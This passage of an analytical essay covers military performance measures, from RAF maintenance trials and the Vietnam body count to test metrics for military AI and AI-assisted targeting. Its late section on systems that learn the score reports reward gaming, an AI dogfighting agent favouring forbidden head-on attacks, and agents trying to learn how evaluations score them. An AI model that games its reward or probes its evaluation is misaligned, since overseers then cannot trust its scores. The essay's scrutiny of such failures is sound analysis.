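Serviceability is worst in the squadron that flies most and perfect in the one that does not fly. A commander who insisted on 70 per cent serviceability would limit this squadron to 876 flying hours, an average of only 1.2 aircraft in the air at any moment. The Air Ministry's account of the reform does not give the target that squadrons had to meet, so it is unclear how much flying such a rule prevented in practice.

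The illustration assumes that the ground crew can handle twice the work. If they can't, extra flying only lengthens the queue of aircraft waiting for maintenance. A serviceability of 40 per cent could therefore mean that a squadron is flying hard, that it is short of mechanics or spares, or that its aircraft are unreliable. The commander also needs the flying hours to tell these apart.

High serviceability is still worth having when a unit must respond suddenly. *Planned Flying and Servicing*, a training paper that the Officers Advanced Training School issued in June 1945, classed fighter and bomber squadrons as having "fleeting opportunity". A fighter squadron might have an hour to meet a raid, and it could not use aircraft that were under repair during that hour. The paper classed routine anti-submarine patrols separately, because the opportunity for them varied but kept returning. A squadron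 could usually make up a missed patrol on another day. Even Coastal Command had exceptions, such as a convoy battle lasting a few days, when a squadron might have no later chance to make up a missed sortie.

### The trial with 502 Squadron

The analysts tested their ideas on 502 Squadron, which flew twin-engined Whitleys. They had it fly routine anti-submarine patrols with every serviceable aircraft whenever the weather allowed. They then added one sortie at a time to each day of flyable weather, until one aircraft was always waiting for men to work on it.

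This waiting aircraft showed that the ground crew as a whole had no spare time. If no aircraft were waiting, some men might be idle and the squadron could fly more, but once several were waiting, more flying would only lengthen the queue. By following the rule, the squadron could therefore find the limit of its maintenance labour without guessing it beforehand.

One observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour, so the analysts could work out how long aircraft spent in maintenance and how long they waited for spares. The analysts also recorded how the men spent their time. If a queue formed because one trade was overworked while the others had little to do, the squadron needed a different mix of men.

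In three of the trial's five months, the squadron's flying per aircraft was 61 per cent above its own previous best and 79 per cent above the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period. The Air Ministry history attributes most of this increase to the planning of the flying, since the trial changed little in the maintenance organisation beyond keeping the men fully employed.

A gain of 61 per cent over the squadron's previous best is impressive. But no similar squadron flew under the old system in the same months, so better weather or a better supply of spares could explain part of the gain. The men also knew that scientists were watching them and may have worked harder. 502 Squadron's old record was apparently about 11 per cent above the best average elsewhere (1.79 divided by 1.61), although the two figures may cover different lengths of time. A less capable squadron might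 have had more room to improve, or less ability to do so.

*The Waddington Effect* (Ignizio, 2010) tells the story with more emphasis on maintenance. In this version, Waddington's team collected data, talked to the maintenance crews and watched them work, rather than simply supporting the command's plea for more aircraft or demanding more frequent inspections. Waddington's own history, *O.R. in World War 2*, reported that faults were most common just after an inspection and became rarer as the aircraft flew on. This suggested that mechanics were disturbing parts that had been working well, so a commander who ordered more inspections to raise serviceability might have lowered it.

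Fewer inspections and better planning could both have increased flying, so the two explanations are compatible. Ignizio's contrast with the plea for more aircraft is less convincing. According to the Air Ministry history, the analysts' first reports confirmed that the command needed more aircraft for a larger offensive, and the reports helped it get some from the Americans.

### Flying hours as the new task

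After the trial, the analysts helped design a system that gave every squadron a flying task and enough men to carry it out. Headquarters could then compare each squadron's flying with its task, whatever type of aircraft the squadron had. As Hendrie reports, Slessor told the Admiralty in about February 1943 that the system was arriving in a "difficult period of availability", when the command also had to modify some of its four-engined aircraft for very long range.

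The command also improved its records of lost flying. An early study found that one group had cancelled about 16 per cent of the sorties it had ordered, mostly because of weather. The group had wanted other sorties, about 5 per cent of the total, but never ordered them because the weather was obviously too bad. These did not appear as cancellations, so a group could have lowered its cancellation rate by ordering fewer sorties on doubtful days. The Air Ministry history does not report that any group did this. The command told groups to schedule every sortie they wanted, whatever the forecast, and to record each one that crews cancelled or cut short. Across the command, the loss was about a quarter.

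By 1945 the Officers Advanced Training School was teaching a similar method. Its example was a training airfield that could operate 20 aircraft at once for ten hours a day, on 20 fit days a month:

20 aircraft × 10 hours × 20 days = 4,000 hours

Each aircraft spent about three hours in every ten taxiing and refuelling, so the unit's servicing task was to provide 28 serviceable aircraft a day to keep 20 in the air. Serviceability still mattered under this system, but planners worked out how many serviceable aircraft the unit needed from the flying it had to do.

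The school also wanted each unit to keep a pool of extra aircraft, about half of them unserviceable. In bad weather, when aircraft didn't fly and few came in for inspection, the ground crews worked on the unserviceable half. When the weather cleared, the unit had more ready aircraft and could catch up. A commander who judged the unit by serviceability would have counted the unserviceable aircraft against it.

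Staffs checked the system by calculating flying hours per aircraft and per servicing man. A unit could raise its hours per aircraft by obtaining more mechanics, or its hours per man by obtaining more aircraft. Staffs could detect either by looking at both figures. In the school's example, a unit that meets its task with high hours per aircraft and low hours per man probably has too many men.

Neither figure shows whether the flying helped protect ships. A patrol squadron could do well on both by flying long hours over empty sea. Flying hours measure effort, so they were better for judging a maintenance system than a campaign against U-boats.

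Military analysts still study the choice between readiness and use. Semmel (2026), in *The Readiness–Utilization Trade Space in U.S. Army Aviation*, concludes that readiness depends jointly on metrics, policies and information quality. In the study, more accurate fault predictions improved performance, but the benefit diminished beyond moderate accuracy. Better sensors alone may therefore do little for a unit if its commanders reward the wrong thing.

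### How much wartime gaming the evidence supports

The Air Ministry's account of planned flying does not accuse squadrons of keeping aircraft on the ground to protect their serviceability. The squadrons may have lacked a method for matching flying to labour. The trial shows that a squadron could fly much more, but not that anyone had deliberately limited flying.

Inflated claims of aircraft shot down are also weak evidence of gaming, because gunners often could not see what had happened to their targets. Coastal Command had the same trouble with attacks on ships. The Air Ministry history describes crews' evidence of damage as often untrustworthy, "though not intentionally", and analysts later relied on films of the attacks. Some gunners and aircrew may have exaggerated to get credit, but comparing claims with enemy losses shows only the size of the error, not how much of it was deliberate.

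Deliberate gaming may have been less common in wartime than in later bureaucracies. Stockfisch (1976) argues in the RAND report *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* that wartime units were short of resources and had strong incentives, including their own survival, to make the most of them. A crew that exaggerated the effect of a useless weapon might have to keep using it. Many measures were also invisible to the men whose work they described. Analysts at headquarters calculated a sweep rate from logs and used it to choose search areas or equipment, so a navigator gained little by trying to influence it.

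Wartime evidence of units gaming their measures is thin, perhaps partly because few people looked for it. Official histories and analysts' memoirs are not the most likely places to find a squadron's private tricks. Uncovering them would require comparing reports with independent records in units whose commanders were under pressure to produce a good figure.

### Practice scores

Crews also used scores to improve their performance. Morse and Kimball recommended scored practice exercises for tasks that crews seldom performed in real operations, such as spotting a submarine. They estimated that exercises taking about 10 per cent of operational effort could raise effectiveness by a factor of two to four.

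If that estimate was right, practice was well worth the time. A command with 1,000 flying hours would use 100 for practice. If practice doubled effectiveness, the remaining 900 would achieve as much as 1,800 hours without practice, and if it quadrupled effectiveness, as much as 3,600. Practice would make up for the lost hours if it improved performance by just over 11 per cent.

Competition gave bored crews a reason to concentrate, and they learned their results soon enough to correct mistakes. The organisers knew where the practice target was, so they did not have to rely on a crew's own account. Crews also needed nearly the same skill to score well as they needed in combat.

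The benefit depends on how closely the exercise resembles a patrol. A crew that always practises in clear weather against a submarine in a known area can become very good at the exercise while improving little on patrol. The danger grows if senior officers use the scores to decide promotions, because a squadron then has reason to prefer easy exercises and send its best crews. Changing the conditions without warning would reduce both problems.

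### The Vietnam body count

Gaming is much better documented in the American war in Vietnam. That war had no continuous front line whose movement could show progress. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there until 1968, tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and his headquarters measured progress by counting enemy dead. Superiors also used this count to judge officers in the field.

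Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's systems analysis office, wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that an officer faced no penalty for overstating enemy losses. If he reported few, his superiors might ask why he had lost so many of his own men for so little.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and about two-thirds replied. In *The War Managers* (1977) he reported that 61 per cent thought the body count was often inflated and only 2 per cent considered it a valid way to measure progress. One general blamed "the incredible interest shown by people like McNamara", the Secretary of Defense.

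Kinnard collected these opinions after American troops had left, when generals had reason to distance themselves from an unpopular number. They are still useful evidence, because the generals were criticising a system they had helped to run. The survey did not measure the size of the error. Defense Department officials thought the reported totals should be cut by about 30 per cent, which would lower the official count of enemy dead for 1965 to 1974 from 950,765 to about 666,000.

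British anti-aircraft gunners had claimed about twice as many aircraft as they destroyed, so their claims needed to be cut by 50 per cent. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone was cheating. The evidence of gaming in Vietnam comes more from the incentives and the generals' testimony than from the 30 per cent figure.

That correction also doesn't account for the many civilians among the dead, which was a worse problem. Guenter Lewy, in *America in Vietnam* (1978), assumed that civilians made up a third of the corrected total, which leaves about 444,000 enemy soldiers. His fraction was an assumption, but an Army inquiry into one operation found reason for serious concern about civilian deaths.

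Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, pressed his units for high body counts. The division reported killing 10,899 enemy soldiers but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Officers attributed the gap partly to night fighting and helicopter attacks, after which soldiers could not easily collect weapons. In 1972 the Army's inspector general estimated that there might have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of these people died and the division counted them as enemy soldiers, they made up 46 to 64 per cent of its body count.

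The inquiry's estimate is uncertain, and it cannot establish how many civilians were killed because soldiers were under pressure for a high count. But the operation illustrates the difference between falsifying a report and changing what people do. An inspector who counts the dead can catch an officer who adds ten imaginary bodies to his report. But if the officer's men kill ten farmers and report ten enemy dead, the number of bodies is correct, and the inspector would have to find out who the dead were. A more accurate count would not protect other farmers.

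Even an honest count of enemy dead would have been a weak guide to progress. Pentagon analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could reduce its losses by fighting less often. A rising count might mean that American tactics were improving or that the enemy had decided to attack more, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

### Why reports deteriorate

Stockfisch explains in general terms how such incentives spoil information. Subordinates know that their superiors will use reports to set future tasks, distribute resources and decide rewards. A unit may therefore hide some of its ability so that it gets an easier task, or so that it can exceed the task when that is rewarded. It could lie outright but doesn't need to, because equipment does break down and bad weather does stop work, which makes a self-serving forecast hard to distinguish from a cautious one.

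Superiors expect this and may set unreachable goals in the hope that people will try harder. Stockfisch warns that the tactic can backfire once subordinates realise the plan is impossible. Superiors can also send more inspectors and demand more detail, but subordinates then have more details to manipulate, and the original problem remains.

The same incentives could have affected the wartime maintenance studies. At Lyneham, Transport Command's main British base, observers recorded each man's work every half-hour and found that an airman did seven and a half hours' work at his trade in a day on duty. The analysts used this figure to calculate how many men a unit needed, so a gang that worked slowly under observation could have obtained more men for the same flying. In the 502 Squadron trial, a slow ground crew could have kept an aircraft waiting sooner than necessary, which would have stopped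 the flying from rising. There is no evidence that either happened, and watching individual men would have made obvious delay difficult.

Stockfisch wrote mainly about the peacetime Defense Department, where the services competed for money. In his view, analysts had become advocates, and rival offices could use untested combat models to reach opposite conclusions that looked equally objective. He wanted the services to have fixed budgets and more freedom to spend them, so that they would gain by discovering what worked. He explains how competition for money distorted the figures but does not measure by how much. More freedom would let a service make good use of sound information, but it would also make it easier for the service to protect a favourite weapon.

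### Goodhart's law and its types

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated a general version of the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording is too strong for scored practice, where crews treated their score as a target and improved.

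*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four types. The military cases in the table fit them reasonably well.

| Type | How the measure fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses good luck | A weapon that leads by four successes to two |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds at ordinary values fails at extreme ones | Serviceability close to 100 per cent |
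| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the result, because something else linked them | Few rounds per claimed aircraft at coastal batteries |
| Adversarial | People with their own aims exploit the measure | The Vietnam body count |

The regressional type has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a squadron's score is its true ability plus luck, and both follow the usual bell-shaped distribution. The share of a high score that the squadron can expect to repeat is

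variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

Variance measures how widely ability or luck differs between squadrons. If the two variances are equal, a squadron that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. A commander who rewards it will often see its score fall the next month, even if nothing has changed. When the counts are small, luck varies more and the fall is larger.

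Serviceability is an extremal case because raising it helps only up to a point. A squadron with nearly all its aircraft broken can fly more by repairing some, so a commander may reasonably conclude that higher serviceability brings more flying. But he can push the figure to 100 per cent only by keeping aircraft out of the air.

A commander could have improved the recorded score of inland guns by moving them to the coast, where nobody could check claims against wrecks. The score would have risen even if no gunner cheated, but the move itself would not have made the guns shoot down any more aircraft.

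Only the adversarial type requires people to work against the purpose of the measure. Some officers in Vietnam wanted a good report or a promotion, and they could get it by reporting a number their superiors could not easily check. Commanders create the same temptation when they reward units for self-reported results. Schemes that award points for drone strikes try to reduce this temptation by requiring video. Video can help confirm that a strike happened, but it may not show whether the target was worth attacking.

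## Test scores for military AI systems

Wartime analysts worked from records of weapons already in use. An official deciding whether to field a new AI system has few such records and has to rely on tests. If the system detects tanks in drone video, testers can run it on images whose contents they know and count its mistakes. This measures how it performed on those images, but the commander needs to know how much it would help in an operation, where tanks may be much rarer and a person has to deal with every alert.

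### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can miss a target or raise a false alarm. Recall is the share of real targets it finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects it marks as targets. Precision is the share of its alerts that are for real targets. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct, including when it correctly raises no alert.

Suppose a detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent scans 10,000 objects, of which 20 are targets.

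| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless objects | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| All | 119 | 9,881 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 119 alerts are real, so the detector's precision is 16 per cent, although its accuracy is 99 per cent. Software that never raised an alert would be useless but 99.8 per cent accurate. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent.

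Precision depends on how common the targets are. If p is the share of objects that are targets,

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

| Targets among the objects | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 500 | 16% |

If half of the test images show targets but far fewer do in the field, precision can fall from 99 per cent to 16 per cent even though the software works just as well. The gunners' rounds per aircraft similarly depended on the mix of seen and unseen bombers. A buyer can ask for the recall and the false alarm rate, then recalculate precision for the share of images expected to show targets in the field. In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.19 per cent for half of the field alerts to be real.

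Testers sometimes combine precision and recall in a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the example has an F1 score of 0.27. One that found only 3 of the 20 targets but raised no false alarms would score 0.26. A unit clearing mines would much prefer the first detector, while an officer who had no time to check alerts before attacking might prefer the second. The Department of Defense warns that people with real missions usually prefer one model to another even when both have the same F1. It wants testers to ask users how much each kind of mistake matters, much as Morse and Kimball wanted the commander to help choose the measure.

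The choice of score can also reverse a ranking when the software estimates a quantity, such as a target's position. Suppose model A is always wrong by 20 metres, while model B is wrong by 5 metres nine times in ten and by 100 metres the rest of the time. Model B has the smaller average error, 14.5 metres. But if testers square the errors before averaging, which gives large ones more weight, A does better, with a score of 400 against about 1,020 for B. A commander worried about shells landing near his own troops would probably choose A.

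Small counts are as much of a problem for testers of military AI as they were for wartime analysts. If a detector finds 19 of 20 targets in a test, its true recall could reasonably be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 per cent. It would have to find 59 targets in a row for testers to be fairly confident that its recall exceeds 95 per cent.

### An operator's hour

An operator who needs two minutes to check each alert would spend almost four hours on the 119 alerts, including 3 hours and 20 minutes on false alarms. The system may still save time, because looking at all 10,000 objects for five seconds each would take about 14 hours.

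Now suppose the operator has only one hour and knows that half of the targets are probably in a certain tenth of the area. The table is based on the assumptions that an operator searching without the detector recognises 90 per cent of the targets they look at, and that one checking an alert always judges it correctly.

| How the operator spends the hour | Targets found |
|---|---|
| Searching the whole area at random | 1.3 |
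| Checking alerts from the whole area | 4.8 |
| Searching the likeliest tenth without the detector | 6.5 |
| Checking alerts from the likeliest tenth | 9.5, in 39 minutes |

The detector does much better than a random search but worse than an operator who knows where to look. It works best when such an operator chooses where to run it. None of this is apparent from its recall or precision on test images.

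Operators also misjudge alerts. Suppose they confirm 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. They would then report 17 targets and 5 harmless objects from the 119 alerts. About 77 per cent of these reports would be right, compared with 16 per cent of the detector's alerts, but the operators and detector together would miss two more targets than the detector alone. If a long run of false alarms led the operators to dismiss half of the real alerts, they would find nine or ten targets. Testers therefore have to measure the operator and the detector together.

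To find out what the detector adds, testers could give it to some shifts at random and withhold it from others. All shifts would have the same time limit and similar scenes in which the testers know where the targets are. The testers would count targets reported, harmless objects reported as targets, and minutes used. As with the guns on merchant ships, the comparison should include every shift that had the detector, even if the operators ignored it, because an official can decide whether to issue a detector but cannot ensure that people use it well.

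### What official guidance requires

The main American rules for testing military AI systems under realistic conditions are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. A test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will adapt other measures to the mission. Testers must also evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its users. The manual calls for assessing how often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and whether users can predict what it will do and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

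Some of the manual's terms can mislead. "Response time" means how quickly the system responds, and "workload" means how much work the system can handle. An analyst who wants to know how long a person takes to decide, or how much of a shift false alarms take up, needs separate measures. The manual calls for tests of operators' mental and physical responses. But the Department of Defense (2025) acknowledges in a guidebook on autonomous systems that measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature.

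The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Yet in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, plans to have AI agents help with work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. The department and the intelligence agencies have sought proposals for software to test how models work with people, act as agents and respond to deliberate attacks on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

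In a December 2025 law, Congress also required a new team to develop an assessment framework, including performance standards, for the whole department (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and will close by 2030, according to the entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

Britain's main directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). AGORA's summary lists principles such as reliability and human centricity, and guidance on safety and assurance, but no particular scores. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, suggests that testers who have found no negative evidence at all probably haven't looked hard enough. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for shared testing arrangements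 across the alliance, but it also sets out principles rather than scores.

The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising the measures as a system develops, because technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance. This is sensible while developers are still learning what users need. But developers who can change the measure after seeing the results can choose one that makes the system look good, so testers should keep at least one measure of mission performance fixed.

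### Who does the testing

Test agencies in each American military service plan and run operational tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests of systems on a central list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the director's office. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that some of the office's functions were redundant and affected how quickly the department could field weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

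The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report includes tables of civilian posts and of programs on the oversight list.

| | Civilian posts | Programs on the list | Programs per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 89 | 265 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 173 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 173 | 3.8 |

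The first row uses the program list for fiscal year 2024 and the number of posts in May 2025, and the other two rows use the 2025 list. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) puts the number of posts before the cuts at 126, which would make the reduction larger. Programs per post is a poor measure of oversight, because the office can improve it by dropping programs from the list. The staff's accounts are more informative. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

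These figures cover all weapons. Responsibility for AI lies mainly with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who has reported to the department's head of research and engineering since August 2025 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). The officer's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled 3 of its 10 posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The department knew of 378 uses of AI at the time.

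The January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it named testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. There is a good argument for speed, since troops gain nothing from a tool that is still waiting for approval, and early trials with real users can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. The department also ordered measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. Usage and mission impact will be the main basis for future funding. But a manager can raise usage by making a tool compulsory, even if the tool slows everyone down. Mission impact is much closer to the objective, but the strategy leaves others to work out how to measure it.

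### From the test to the field

Militaries publish few direct comparisons of test scores and field results. In August 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The removal makes such comparisons harder for outsiders.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave one of the few military examples with numbers when he described an experimental target recognition program. Its developers first used images from a sensor used to look for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, the program's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, though its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson's account was brief and no sample size was published, so the exact figures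 deserve little weight. But a fall this large would have been serious in an operation, particularly if operators relied on the program's stated confidence.

Hospitals have published better evidence. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on the records of 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often it would give a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The developer had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63. This measure does not depend on how common sepsis is, so a difference in sepsis rates cannot explain the gap. At the alert level they studied, the system missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had it.

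A detector can also get worse after a successful test because the enemy changes its behaviour or the surroundings change. The Department of Defense calls this drift and recommends comparing recent images with the test images to check for it. The department's manual also requires a plan for monitoring systems after fielding. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Because the ten cases were chosen, they cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole department.

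Monitoring is difficult because operators learn about false alarms when they check them, but may never learn about the targets the detector missed. Measuring recall in the field requires knowing how many targets were present, just as calculating the wartime sweep rate required an estimate of the number of U-boats.

If the share of real alerts in the earlier example fell from 16 to 9 per cent, the enemy might have withdrawn half of its 20 vehicles, or it might have kept all 20 in place and hidden them well enough to halve the detector's recall. In both cases the detector would find nine or ten targets and raise about 100 false alarms, so the commander would need another source, such as patrols or a different sensor, to tell which had happened.

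### When the model changes overnight

Wartime equipment changed slowly enough for analysts to collect some results before the next change. The 10-centimetre radar, for example, took months to spread through Coastal Command. A developer can replace an AI model on every computer in one night. The new version may behave differently even if its interface looks the same, so results from the old version may not apply to it.

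New field results may take too long to collect. If 20 targets appear in a month, a new version whose true recall has dropped to 85 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least 19 of them, and its users could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

AI testers have an advantage over the wartime analysts, who could not repeat a month in the Bay of Biscay with different radar. The testers can run the old and new versions of a system on the same images in a few hours, so any difference in the results must come from the software, not the weather or the enemy.

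Testing works less well when developers reuse the same images. Suppose they build 20 versions, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, test them all on the same 100 targets and keep the best. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the one they keep will typically score about 95 per cent. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without any dishonesty. To prevent it, the Department of Defense requires a separate set of test data that the developers never see. The set should also grow over time and include situations that the training data did not cover.

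### Simulation at scale

Gunners in September 1940 could not fire enough shells to measure their success precisely, but AI testers can run a simulated mission a million times. This reduces the random error in a 95 per cent success rate to about 0.02 percentage points. Testers can also simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous for a live test.

The precision gained from many simulated runs can give false confidence, because more runs do not correct a mistake in the simulation. If the simulator leaves out smoke and the software fails in smoke, a million runs will produce a precise but wrong score. AI models may also respond to image details that people would not notice or think to include in a simulation. The Department of Defense therefore wants live tests to check the simulations, but admits that these will probably cover only a small part of the conditions that matter. Testers cannot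 confirm that the simulator is right for conditions without live results.

### Systems that learn the score

In 1943, a navigator might have tried to improve his squadron's figures, but his radar set was not designed to pursue a score. Reinforcement learning trains a system to pursue one by having it try many actions and repeat those that earn the most reward. The system can therefore find actions that score well without serving its intended purpose, even if no one means to cheat.

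The guidebook calls the reward the natural measure of such a system's performance, on the grounds that any better measure would also make a better reward. This assumes that testers can put everything they care about into the reward. A pilot may recognise a reckless manoeuvre immediately but be unable to write a formula for recklessness that works in every simulated fight. Testers who use only the reward will also miss whatever its designers left out.

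An AI system can win a simulated contest with tactics that would be dangerous in a real aircraft. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. An aircraft took damage while its opponent was within gun range and pointed almost straight at it. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in the simulator. It reportedly favoured head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

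It is debatable whether the agent was gaming the score. The task was to win simulated gunfights, and the agent won them. The rule protects pilots in training, and a commander might accept the risk of collision for an uncrewed aircraft in a real war. But a simulated crash kills nobody, so the agent could learn to take risks that a pilot has good reason to avoid. The agents also received exact information about their opponents' positions, which real sensors could not always provide. The 5–0 result was therefore good evidence that the agent was skilled at that contest, but much weaker evidence that it was ready to fly a real aircraft.

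DARPA's later flight tests used other measures. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents made 21 flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and some of the last flights were dogfights against a crewed F-16. Testers checked whether the agents followed the training rules and kept a safe distance, and whether the safety pilots had to take over. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won. In related flights in a jet trainer, researchers put sensors on the pilots to study how much they trusted the automation.

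These measures suited a first flight near other people, but an agent that avoided every fight would also follow the rules and never need rescuing. Testers need to measure both safety and success in combat, preferably in situations the agent did not encounter in training. They may also need to hide the scoring method from the agent, since recent investigations have found AI agents trying to learn how an evaluation scores them.

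## Counting targets, speed and kills in AI-assisted operations

Once a military AI system is in use, its users produce figures such as targets struck, time saved and vehicles destroyed. These figures come from real operations, an advantage over test scores. But most of them measure output or effort, yet officials have often presented them as evidence of success.

### Targets per day and per hour

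The best-known figures concern the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps American staffs choose targets. It is a decision-support system, meaning that it proposes or ranks options for a human to decide on. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes The Washington Post as reporting that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

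Neither figure shows how much Maven contributed. The number of targets struck also depends on aircraft, missiles and enemy defences, and Stanley did not estimate how many targets the same forces would have struck without Maven.

Some earlier claims did include a comparison. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one American targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The same year Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, described an Army corps that used Maven and about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

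Such gains are valuable if the targets remain valid. Suppose 5 per cent of approved targets are mistakes at the slower pace and 10 per cent at the faster one.

| | Approved per hour | Valid | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| With the software | 80 | 72 | 8 |

The officer approves two and a half times as many valid targets and makes five times as many mistakes. Targets per hour would rise by the same amount if every target he approved were valid.

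Israeli claims have caused more dispute. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that a target-generation system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that the military attacked half of them. Before that, he said, it had produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year. This is roughly a 700-fold increase, but it compares a wartime daily rate with an annual total, and the standard for what counted as a target may also have changed.

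In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on another Israeli system, Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. They said the military had checked a sample and found that about 90 per cent of the people marked were linked to militant groups. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently.

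The reported sample is unusual because it measured whether targets were valid, unlike the totals for Iran. But even if it was accurate, it did not measure how many bystanders the attacks killed.

### What the strikes achieved

By November 2026 Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who argued that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His point is that the software was built to produce military targets and could not determine whether striking more of them would win the war.

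Later strikes probably also achieved less than earlier ones. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. If planners struck the most important sites first, the last thousand targets mattered less than the first thousand, although each thousand adds the same amount to the total. Faster targeting would then exhaust the list sooner without making the remaining targets more useful to strike.

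Maven may have worked well in a campaign whose strategy was wrong, just as an accurate bomber could attack a factory that Germany did not need, so the disappointing outcome does not prove that the software failed. To judge Maven's effect on the campaign, an analyst would need to estimate what the same strategy would have achieved with slower targeting.

On the first day of the war, an attack on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations, which blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from assumptions nobody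 challenges, and that AI can speed them up. He thought the greatest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

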